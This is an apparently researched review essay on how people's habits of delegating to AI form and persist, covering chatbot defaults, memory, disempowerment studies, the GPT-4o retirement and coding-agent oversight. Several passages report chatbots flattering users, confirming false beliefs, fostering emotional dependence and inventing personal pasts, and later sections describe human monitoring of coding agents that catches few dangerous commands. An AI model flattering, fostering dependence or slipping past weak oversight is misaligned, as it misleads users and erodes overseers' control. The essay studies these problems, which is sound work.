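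Researchers disagree about whether an AI should object to rudeness. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025) argues that AI agents should hold users to norms of respect, since always serving the user could make disrespect seem normal. Lima and Morisseau expect scolding to backfire, because people who feel controlled often do more of what they were told not to do. Both sides base their arguments mostly on how people treat each other.

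### Treating AI as a servant

Kelly objects more broadly to giving orders. He accepts that AIs might not mind being slaves, but thinks the relationship corrupts the master, and that "people who mistreat AIs will also mistreat people". He draws a parallel with cruelty to animals, but it is weaker than it looks, because an animal can suffer and its owner knows it. Someone who orders a chatbot to rewrite an email, believing that it feels nothing, isn't practising cruelty.

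Gu and colleagues' version of the argument doesn't depend on what the AI feels. They worry that people who grow used to commanding articulate, capable systems that rarely resist will find it harder to treat other people as equals. This is plausible, but it requires norm leakage to last. Earp and colleagues mention a similar fear that violent video games lead to real-life violence, but recent reviews of the evidence found no clear link.

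The other part of Kelly's objection concerns moral status, meaning whether an AI's own interests count. He argues that people who see an AI as a slave will dismiss any sign of awareness as mechanical, however much the system develops. Reinecke and colleagues assume that AI systems are not sentient and won't be for the foreseeable future. If so, ordering them about wrongs nobody. But if AI systems did become sentient, a norm formed under the old assumption might well persist.

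Other roles also prejudge the matter. A person who treats a chatbot as a friend acts as if it had needs. Cahn and Schneier worry that such users will forget they are dealing with a company's product. Someone who calls the AI a tool assumes it has no interests.

A servant, unlike a slave, can refuse orders. Earp and colleagues point out that soldiers and employees are supposed to refuse illegal or unethical orders, and argue that developers should build similar limits into AI systems that take instructions. Many chatbots already have such limits, but users often find ways around them, and people disagree about which orders a system should refuse.

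## How do products hold habits in place, and how could they loosen them?

Norms about AI differ between offices, schools and countries, but most people use chatbots from the same few companies, so one design decision can affect the habits of hundreds of millions of people. Chatbots usually give complete answers unless someone asks for less. Many also remember their users, tend to stay in whatever role a long conversation has given them, and are trained partly on what people approve of. These features could make delegation easier to continue than to give up, though researchers have only partly measured the effects. The remedies tried so far have had mixed results, and some make the product less convenient.

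### Complete answers by default

If the dental manager pastes in a complaint and types "reply?", she gets a finished email by default. To get comments on a draft of her own, she has to write the draft and then ask for them, which always takes more effort.

Liu and colleagues contrast AI assistants with a mentor, who would eventually notice that a student kept asking for solutions without learning anything, and would change approach. They argue that the assistants lack a mentor's long-term aim, because they answer almost everything instantly and in full and refuse only for safety reasons. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, describes the temptation students face when they can get exactly the answer they want with little or no effort.

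A default only partly determines how people use a chatbot. The Middlebury students who used ordinary ChatGPT had come to study a topic, and most asked it for explanations. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, where people solved fractions, most of those with an assistant mainly wanted answers. They were paid the same whatever they answered, so they had little reason to work the problems out themselves.

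People at work often just want the job finished, too. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a 2026 Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave secondary-school teachers in Türkiye a general AI tool. It could have helped with many parts of teaching, but the teachers mostly had it produce materials, which they used with minimal revision. Their students lost some motivation and confidence, although nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores fell only among the students of weaker teachers. The experiment didn't compare tools with different defaults, so the teachers could equally have delegated because they were busy.

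### Memory makes delegation cheaper

Many chatbots store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Suppose a reply to a patient takes the manager ten minutes to write. In January, delegating it to a chatbot takes six minutes, because she has to explain the practice's prices and refund policy and then correct the draft. By June the chatbot has stored this information, and delegating takes one minute. She still writes as fast as before, but writing the reply herself now takes nine minutes longer than delegating it, up from four in January.

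A chatbot's memory also makes it harder to switch to another product. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several AI models, some participants kept working with one model because it already had their context and switching would take effort. Some also blamed their own instructions when an answer disappointed them, and reworded the request instead of trying a different model. Others switched easily. One brainstormed with ChatGPT before switching to another model, and another chose between modes of Google's Gemini depending on whether speed or logic mattered more.

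People can change how they use a chatbot without switching companies. The manager could keep hers and start asking it for criticism. Memory might even help, since a system with access to her earlier drafts could point out that she always sounds defensive about bills.

Shi and colleagues would limit what chatbots remember from emotional conversations. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest in *Who's in Charge?* that a model that remembered a person's values might be less likely to lead her away from them. Both could be right if developers can separate what a user cares about from what she confided in an emotional conversation.

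### Long conversations keep a model in its role

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so its earlier behavior influences what it does next. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, measured how long one such pattern of behavior lasts, using a scale from 0, where the model encourages the user to turn to friends, family or professionals, to 6, where it presents itself as the user's only support.

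Chen used hidden instructions to start some conversations in a role that encouraged dependence and others in a role with firm boundaries. Once the roles were established, Chen replaced the instructions with generic ones and continued both kinds of conversation with the same neutral messages. The two kinds stayed about 60 points apart on an index from 0 to 100, though they should have converged if the roles had come only from the instructions.

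A role reached full strength within about six turns. Adding neutral conversation hardly shifted it, but deleting the messages that had pushed the model in one direction undid their effect. The role also persisted when Chen had a generic assistant, with no special instructions, continue an existing conversation that had a dependent tone.

These results come from three small open models and mostly artificial conversations, so larger commercial chatbots may behave differently. Human raters agreed well about extreme replies but hardly at all about the ones in between, which are the kind most real conversations contain, so Chen makes no claims about how common the problem is. In a separate comparison, 46 percent of the role's effect remained after the instructions were removed, compared with 78 percent of the effect of facts about the user, so a role may persist no more than anything else a user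 has told the model.

Real conversations with ChatGPT about tasks showed little sign of the dependent role. The manager can also escape an established role by opening a new chat, unless the memory feature carries the role over, and she probably opens one for each email anyway. Someone who has kept one companion conversation going for months would have to give up its history to start over.

### Conversations that could disempower people

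Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which responses are better. If people favour responses that make decisions for them, training could produce more such responses, which would make delegation even more attractive.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this at Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked at the time. They used software to screen and rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In their terms, an interaction disempowers someone if it leaves her with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really her own, or with actions that go against her values. Because they could rarely see what happened after a conversation, they mostly rated its potential to do these things:

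| Kind of potential | What could happen | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The AI's moral verdicts replace the user's own | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The AI takes over decisions that depend on the user's values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

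Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076 percent. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The software's ratings were nearly always within one level of a human's, but one level is a large difference on a four-level scale, so the figures are rough.

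The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations about software development, which made up around 40 percent of use.

In a few conversations, users revealed that some harm had happened. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of action distortion in 0.018 percent. In a typical case of action distortion, a user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not come back and tell it.

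Sharma and colleagues would not count most of the dental manager's week as disempowering. They don't treat losing a skill as a harm in itself, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The spreadsheet formula is a technical matter, and the phone system is a minor decision. Only the message to her sister is the kind of delegation they worry about. The study is therefore much more informative about rare, personal forms of deference than about routine delegation at work.

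### A rise that nobody can explain

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent throughout.

Users talked more about personal matters as the year went on, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. The rise took several months, which doesn't fit a sudden effect from the new models Anthropic released in May. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude.

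The mix of people who left ratings may also have changed. Suppose that each month 90 users leave ratings to complain about broken code and 10 rate a conversation about their marriage. If a better model halves the coding complaints, the marriage conversations rise from 10 to 18 percent of ratings, even though people confide no more than before. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations, so the rise is weak evidence that people are becoming more deferential.

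### Why people might approve

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential and across topics.

Flattery may explain some of the approval. When a conversation could distort someone's view of reality, it was usually because Claude had agreed with what the user already believed. But Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone unsure whether to leave a partner may want to be told what to do, and feel relieved when a chatbot tells her. In the conversations flagged for values or actions, users very often asked outright for a verdict or instructions, and they seldom argued with the answer. If they wanted to defer, their approval isn't an error that a better rating system would remove.

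In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf point out that people often prefer to keep control of a decision rather than give it to an AI, even though algorithms can make good decisions. Their experiments concern hiring and forecasting, where participants may feel competent. People who ask a chatbot about a failing relationship may have lost confidence in their own judgment. Someone who wants to keep control of a hiring decision could easily be relieved to let a chatbot decide what to do about their relationship.

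A rating also records only how someone feels at the time. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Nobody showed these users a less directive answer, which they might have liked just as much.

It is less clear that such approval shapes the finished product. Developers commonly train chatbots with a preference model, a separate system that predicts which responses people will favour. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgment and generated 32 responses to each. Selecting the responses that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering, so the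 model did little to encourage or discourage taking over.

A clearer case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery.

### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, and many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model. Others missed its warmth and said losing it was like losing a friend. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI soon did.

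In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. It retired the model on 13 February despite further protests. The company also said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had influenced the personality of its later models.

Users' attachment therefore delayed the model's withdrawal by about six months and changed the products that followed, but didn't prevent it. The case supports the idea that habits can shape design, but it is also evidence against strong lock-in, because nearly everyone had moved to newer models by the time the old one was withdrawn. The remaining 0.1 percent may have been the people who found it hardest to leave, and even that small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people.

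### Few studies can test a remedy

Most tests of ways to discourage delegation come from education. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week article, reports that a Stanford review found some uses of AI more promising than others, with caveats about almost all of them. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in the review's collection offered strong evidence of cause and effect. Of 868 recently added papers, 201 used random assignment or a close substitute, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard.

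Much of the evidence on students comes from universities rather than schools, and Walker and colleagues say it doesn't yet show whether any gains in learning last. Combining studies doesn't necessarily help. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of papers that pool research on AI in education. All 39 papers reached a positive conclusion, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Those uniformly positive conclusions are hard to reconcile with the Stanford review, where several careful experiments found no benefit.

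### Hints instead of answers

ChatGPT and some of its competitors offer a study mode, which asks questions and gives hints before revealing an answer. The best-known evidence for this design is the school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues. Exam scores dropped with an ordinary chatbot but not with one that gave hints, though the drop is uncertain.

Cao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in an experiment with 199 American college students, described in the Stanford review. Students whose chatbot immediately gave the correct answer and an explanation scored higher on the test afterwards than students whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. Yet the students given hints felt more encouraged and more independent, and put in more mental effort.

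Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the hints could explain the difference. The mathematics tutor used guidance from teachers and withheld the answers, while the chatbot in Cao and colleagues' experiment made up its own hints and eventually gave the answer. Giving a good hint depends on knowing where a student is likely to go wrong, which a chatbot can't learn from a general instruction to be less helpful.

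The rules a product sets around its chatbot may also matter. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for American middle schools. The tutor produced a significant gain on the practised material only when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Even then, students showed no significant overall improvement on a later test.

For people at work, the closest thing to a hint is criticism of their own draft. Yao describes Chen and Chan's (2024) study of ad writing, in which experts produced worse ads when an AI drafted the text, and non-experts produced better ads when an AI commented on their drafts. This supports the second version of the dental manager's week, at least for persuasive writing, but it doesn't show that she would keep working that way when busy.

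### Answering before asking

A product could also require users to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Having their own answer to compare should make it harder to adopt the AI's without thinking.

Controlling when students get help from AI has had disappointing effects on learning so far. The Stanford review cites two studies of American college students that found no significant benefit from requiring an attempt first or from having the AI step in when a student seemed to be struggling. In Spain, university students whose access to AI depended on an adaptive system did better on a reading test than students with unrestricted access, but no better than students without AI.

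Answering a question before consulting an AI may still affect trust in it. Islam and colleagues (2026) assigned 42 students in a data-visualisation course to answer first, to verify the AI's output, or to use it freely. Students who answered first rated the AI less credible than those with free access did. Asking students to verify the output made no significant difference.

Lowering people's trust in an AI is an improvement only if they trusted it too much. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, pay and feedback made people better at telling when the AI was right, instead of just more suspicious of it. A rule that made people trust their own first answer more could lead them to overrule a far more capable system when it was right.

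### Making the cost visible

A fixed monthly subscription makes each extra request seem free. In *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, Wang and Lee (2026) studied what happened when Midjourney, a popular image generator, ended its free trial. They compared more than 1.8 million prompts from Midjourney and its competitor BlueWillow to check whether behaviour changed more at Midjourney.

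Users of these services can generate variations and hope for a good one, or they can guide the system with more precise instructions. Wang and Lee found that after the free trial ended, users guided the system more and relied less on chance variations. They also experimented more and reached satisfactory images more easily. They weren't simply saving money, since some forms of guidance cost more than generating variations.

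This is the most encouraging result for loosening habits, because it comes from large-scale ordinary use and concerns how people divide work with the AI. But everyone still had the AI make the picture. A price made people delegate more carefully, and it might do the same for the dental manager while she still writes none of her emails herself.

Huang and Vishnoi's model suggests counting future loss of skill as part of the price. No chatbot shows users that loss, and it would be hard to estimate honestly because the evidence on skill is so uncertain. Companies have sometimes lowered prices for everyday users instead, as when OpenAI added Dots to its cheaper subscription at no extra charge.

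### Developers' written rules

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. Under the constitution, Claude should also support people emotionally while caring that they have other sources of support. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) directs its models to respect users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

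In September 2026 Microsoft AI published its own draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the 37-page document aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and should guide Microsoft's models from 2027. That kind of control doesn't prevent dependence. The dental manager is free to reject the phone system her chatbot recommends, but she signs for it.

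Anthropic's test of what someone would endorse on reflection is sensible, but a model usually has to guess the answer. The manager has never told it whether she wants to stay good at writing difficult emails, and she may never have thought about it. The test mainly helps people who have already decided which skills to keep, and a habit lets someone avoid deciding.

A rule also has to change what the model does. Chen found that a model invented a personal past, such as pets or a working-class childhood, in about 39 percent of turns when users shared experiences and invited it to respond in kind. A single instruction not to claim a past cut this to 1 percent. But a role built up over a long conversation outlasted the instructions that created it, so Chen expects one-off instructions to work poorly against it. A company that wants to discourage dependence would need to test whole conversations,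 because each reply may look harmless by itself.

### Paternalism and the price of being less obliging

An adult who asks for a finished email can reasonably resent getting a writing lesson. She may have patients waiting and no interest in writing better. A chatbot that decides what is good for her takes over a judgment that should be hers, which is close to the problem the lesson is meant to solve. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in acute crisis, because encouraging them to be independent could delay urgent help.

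Paternalism is easier to defend when the user has asked for it. Deming compares learning with AI to Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens and had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards them. When work is quiet, the manager could tell her chatbot to comment on her sensitive emails but not write them. When she's busy, though, she'll want the finished reply. A setting she can switch off with one tap will restrain her very little, but if she can't switch it off at all, she'll probably open another chatbot. A short delay, or a question about whether she still wants the rule, would interrupt the habit and still leave the choice with her.

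The commercial cost is hard to estimate. Users' ratings and the reaction to GPT-4o's removal suggest that companies risk complaints when they make a chatbot less accommodating. Bellwether argues that products built to grow quickly tend to please users rather than protect their long-term development, and that nobody is clearly responsible for the problem. But students given hints in Cao and colleagues' experiment felt more encouraged, and Midjourney's users found satisfying images after they began to take more control. People may not mind extra effort if it feels worthwhile. Memory also gives a company some protection, since users have a reason to put up with an occasional question from a chatbot that remembers a lot about them.

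Whether a product loosens a habit depends largely on who is paying for it. A school can choose a tutor that withholds answers, even if its students would prefer one that doesn't, because the school is the customer and has to care about exam results. The dental manager chooses her own chatbot, so she would have to want the slower one herself.

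## Do habits carry over to more capable systems?

People bring some habits from one system to the next, but most of the evidence concerns how they phrase requests. The closest current example of a move to more capable systems is programmers who have gone from chatting with an AI to directing agents. As they gain experience, they let the agent do more without asking them first, though it is unclear how closely they still watch it.

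Habits could plausibly carry over or lapse. Suppose the dental manager's chatbot gets a far more capable model overnight, but the text box looks the same. When an awkward email arrives, she pastes it in as usual. Now suppose the new system reads the practice's inbox itself and shows her eight proposed replies each morning. She no longer has anything to paste or ask for, so her old routine may lapse, and she has to work out what to do instead.

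### When a change of setting breaks a habit

Psychologists call the second possibility habit discontinuity. According to *Context change and travel mode choice*, by Verplanken, Walker and colleagues, people are more likely to think about what they are doing for a time after a change of setting disrupts their habits. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* (Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina, 2016) describes an experiment with stale popcorn. In a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate far more of it than people with a weak habit, but there was no such difference in a dark room that they didn't associate with popcorn.

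Walker, Thomas and Verplanken's *Old habits die hard* (2015) examined how staff at the environmental charity WWF commuted before and after its British headquarters moved to another town. The researchers surveyed staff 19 months before the move, then one week and four weeks after it. There were around 200 staff, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Old (Commuting) Habits Die Hard*. The share who came by train rose from 19 to 56 percent, and the share who drove fell from 55 to 22.6 percent.

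Those figures alone are weak evidence about habit. The new office was seven minutes' walk from a station instead of 25, and WWF had ended free parking and offered subsidies for public transport, so people with no habits would have switched too. Better evidence comes from how automatic the journey felt, which dropped right after the move by the same amount whether or not people changed how they travelled. Among those who changed, the old habit faded over several weeks while the new one grew.

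A new setting seems to give people a chance to change their habits, but it doesn't determine whether they will. Verplanken and Roy (2016), in *Empowering interventions to promote sustainable lifestyles*, tried to persuade 800 participants, half of whom had recently moved house, to live more sustainably. The campaign worked better on the movers, though this advantage seemed to last only about three months after the move. Haggar, Whitmarsh and Skippon (2019), in *Habit Discontinuity and Student Travel Mode Choice*, found that students who travelled differently after moving house had planned the change beforehand. A review of 130 articles by Whitmarsh, Mitev and colleagues (2025), in *"Moments of Change" and Low-Carbon Behaviors*, found mixed results on whether such moments change behaviour.

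Most AI upgrades change the setting little, since the new model usually sits behind the same text box. People's wording became more varied again after they switched to GPT-4, which suggests that even this kind of upgrade can unsettle a routine a little. An agent that acts on its own is a bigger change. But the cue for the manager's habit may be the awkward email rather than the chatbot, and patients will keep complaining whatever system she uses. An agent that reads her inbox would end a habit of pasting emails into a chatbot, but it would make a habit of handing off awkward emails easier to keep up.

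### What people brought from search engines

Someone who has used a search engine for 20 years has a habit of typing a few keywords. To see whether such habits carried over to chatbots, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (*Trapped by Expectations*, 2025) had 450 people each discuss a decision with ChatGPT, on a topic such as diet or public safety. They were looking for functional fixedness, a tendency to use a new tool only in ways familiar from an old one.

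The researchers found the clearest evidence of habits carrying over in people who often used voice assistants, who gave ChatGPT short commands with little hedging or small talk. The results for search engines are harder to interpret. Daily searchers' typical prompt had about 60 characters, compared with about 23 for people who rarely searched, so they were not typing clipped keywords. The researchers argue that searchers instead carried over the habit of changing a query in small steps. But averaged over a whole session, frequent and infrequent searchers did not differ significantly in how similar their successive prompts were.

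The frequent searchers also spent longer on each answer (about 62 seconds, compared with 36). They read slightly more text per second, so they probably just had longer answers. The researchers suggest that the extra time could instead reflect a habit of checking, which would matter more to the conjecture than wording does.

Experience with older tools only weakly predicted what people expected ChatGPT to be good at, with correlations of about 0.1 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The study didn't randomly assign people to use those tools, so age or education could explain some of the differences. When ChatGPT fell short of their expectations, people wrote more detailed and varied prompts. A far more capable system would disappoint them less often, so they would have fewer reasons to change their habits.

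People can also keep an old habit for one tool without carrying it over to another. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) observed people using both web search and an AI chat. Two participants said they typed keywords into web search and full questions into the chat, and seven others did much the same without mentioning it.

### Good manners towards a desktop computer

In the 1990s the psychologist Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises their experiments, in which people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured it when it was on their team. They did so while denying that a computer deserved such treatment. If these results hold, people carried over their habits from dealing with each other to a machine quite unlike a person.

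In the 1994 politeness experiment, a computer taught each participant some facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated the computer's performance either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if people didn't want to criticise the computer directly. Each group had only ten people.

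In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts. Both groups gave an average of 5.7. Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves had predicted that time and experience would make no difference, because they attributed the effect to brains that evolved when only living things behaved socially. Heyselaar suggests instead that people treat a technology socially only while it is new to them.

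The original result may also have been a fluke, a real risk with only 20 people. Heyselaar raises a third possibility, that participants were polite in both rooms because people today assume all computers are connected. The replication covers only politeness, not the findings on gender or teams. Other work also casts doubt on whether social habits transfer fully from people to machines. In *One size fits all?*, participants did not show robots the same consideration as people in a test designed for humans, even after the researchers adapted the test.

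*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and behave far more like people. But if Heyselaar is right, this response will fade as chatbots become ordinary, and the way people treat them now will be a poor guide to how they treat later systems. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a rival proposal that people gradually build up scripts for dealing with machines and use these instead of the ones they use with each other. This would support the conjecture, since people would meet a far more capable system with scripts they had learned from today's chatbots. The proposal is still a theory rather than a finding.

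### Programmers let the agent run

Programmers who use agents such as Claude Code have already gone from asking for pieces of code to having a system write, run and correct it. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action, such as changing a file, but users could also let it take every action without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports how this changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where Claude stops.)

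Some of this may reflect who the experienced users are. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been ready to trust an agent from the start. Beginners also started with a default that favoured approving each step, so part of the rise may be people discovering a setting they would have preferred all along.

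The longest one in a thousand turns also got longer, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic infers that capability was not the only cause and that models could already handle more than people let them do.

The smooth rise is encouraging for the conjecture because it counts against the rival view that capability alone drives delegation. We would also expect it if people kept their routines from one model to the next. But the product was improving daily and people were taking on more ambitious projects, which could produce the same curve. The longest runs got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, which shows how much their length depends on who is using the product that month.

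### Watching, or no longer watching

With experience, people let the agent run more freely but also interrupt it more. Anthropic explains this as a change in how they supervise. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and the twelfth is a mistake. A beginner who approves every step can refuse the twelfth when the agent asks, without needing to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches, and interrupts it at step 12.

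Complacency could produce the same figures. Both trends are averages over many people, so the users who turned on auto-approval may not be the ones who interrupt. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching a mistake. About 32 percent were to supply technical context or corrections, but 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users left Claude alone in more than 90 percent of turns.

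Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of Claude's requests to take an action. That doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful person would also approve 97 percent if that many were safe. To tell care from carelessness, we need to know how many mistakes people catch. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

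The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. Even so, a drop from 17 to 5 percent within one session looks like a habit forming, with testers paying less attention to the content of each command as they approved more requests.

If approving each step catches so few dangerous commands, people who stopped doing it gave up little protection. This makes the February trend less alarming but doesn't show that watching works better. Someone who misses a dangerous command when asked about it directly might easily miss it in a long list of actions scrolling past.

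Anthropic then changed the default. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. In October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. People who start now may never learn to approve each step, a habit that earlier users took hundreds of sessions to change.

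Habits can also carry over through saved settings. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without their approval. A user writes such a rule once, with one model in mind, but it can stay in force after a better or just different model replaces that one. The new mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so the company can override this habit too.

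### People keep the plan and hand over the rest

Programmers are much more careful about approving plans than single actions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, but 3 percent of single actions. A larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found a similar division in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

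People who knew more about the task handed over more work at a time. Claude took about five actions after a typical instruction from a novice and about 12 after one from an expert. Claude judged that 15 percent of novices' sessions had succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19 percent of the time and everyone else 5 to 7 percent.

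This differs from cognitive surrender because the people who delegated most were also the best able to judge the result. But Claude rated each person's expertise from the same conversation, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that was going well could make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and value, which helps account for differences between tasks but doesn't solve this problem.

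Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers direct agents on their own projects. They describe the work as a cycle that includes planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing and sometimes fixing things by hand. When they applied this description to online discussions, they found developers putting more effort into the plan, having other agents do some of the supervising, and putting advice they kept repeating into files the agent could reuse. Those files record a user's routine in a form that a later system can read, whether or not it needs the advice.

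None of these studies followed the same people from a chatbot to an agent, so they can't show whether someone who delegated to the first also delegated to the second. There is some indirect evidence against habits carrying over. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) matched about 888,000 files in which people had written instructions for agents to the tasks of 748 occupations. The pattern across occupations followed what AI can technically do more closely than it followed how people in those occupations use chatbots. If chat habits were the main influence, we would expect the reverse.

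The comparison is between occupations rather than people, though, and it measures only how similar two descriptions of a task are. Most of the files came from technically skilled early adopters who chose to publish them. An accountant who delegates everything to a chatbot but has never used GitHub, the website that hosts the files, would not appear in the data.

### Smooth performance and late failures

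Engineers and psychologists have studied the same problem in aircraft cockpits and control rooms for decades. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as checking an automated system too rarely and missing failures as a result. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing failures in the automation with constant reliability. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very well with both kinds. So complacency in this experiment seems to have depended on having other work to do, which is also the main reason people delegate to AI.

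A single late failure is a harder test, and closer to what a user of a very good system would face. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), people in a flight simulation juggled several tasks, one of which was automated, and the automation failed only once. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who only had to monitor the automation noticed equally well at either time.

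Experience with automation does little to prevent complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours have probably never seen an error, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that they tend to underestimate the chance of one.

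Trust doesn't always rise, however. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect system is. They expect it to be perfect, so one visible error can reduce their trust disproportionately. A chatbot that makes an obvious mistake every week may keep its users more alert than a much better system would.

Worse monitoring also doesn't necessarily lead to more harm, because a newer agent may take fewer dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes ten dangerous actions in 1,000 and its user catches 17 percent of them. About eight get through. If its successor takes only one dangerous action in 1,000 and the user, now complacent, catches 5 percent, about one gets through. The user is worse off only if that one does more damage than the other eight combined, which might happen if the user has by then given the agent access to their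 bank account.

Briefly doing an automated task by hand can restore attention to it. Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) had people monitor an automated system for 40 minutes, during which they missed most failures. Some then ran the task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, they caught significantly more failures than before. The dental manager could do something similar by writing every tenth reply herself, which would also keep her in practice. But this works only for tasks she can do by hand.

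### Where programmers stop being a guide

Programmers chose to use these tools early and know more than most people about how software fails. In the February study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agent activity on Anthropic's platform for outside developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Software is unusually easy to check, because people can run the code, test it and compare versions before anyone depends on it. As Anthropic acknowledges, checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, so trust could develop more slowly there or take a different form.

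The dental manager has a harder time checking the agent's work than a programmer does. A programmer finds out within seconds that a test has failed, but a patient who is put off by a reply may go to another dentist without saying why. This might keep the manager cautious for longer, or it might lead her to trust the agent sooner because she would see fewer of its mistakes.

Programmers can check a chatbot's work by running tests, but even they would lose this advantage with a far more capable system. They could still run the tests, but the system might have written those too, for reasons they couldn't follow. People have to recognize a mistake before they can interrupt to correct it, so the habit of watching and stepping in could carry over and still be of little use.

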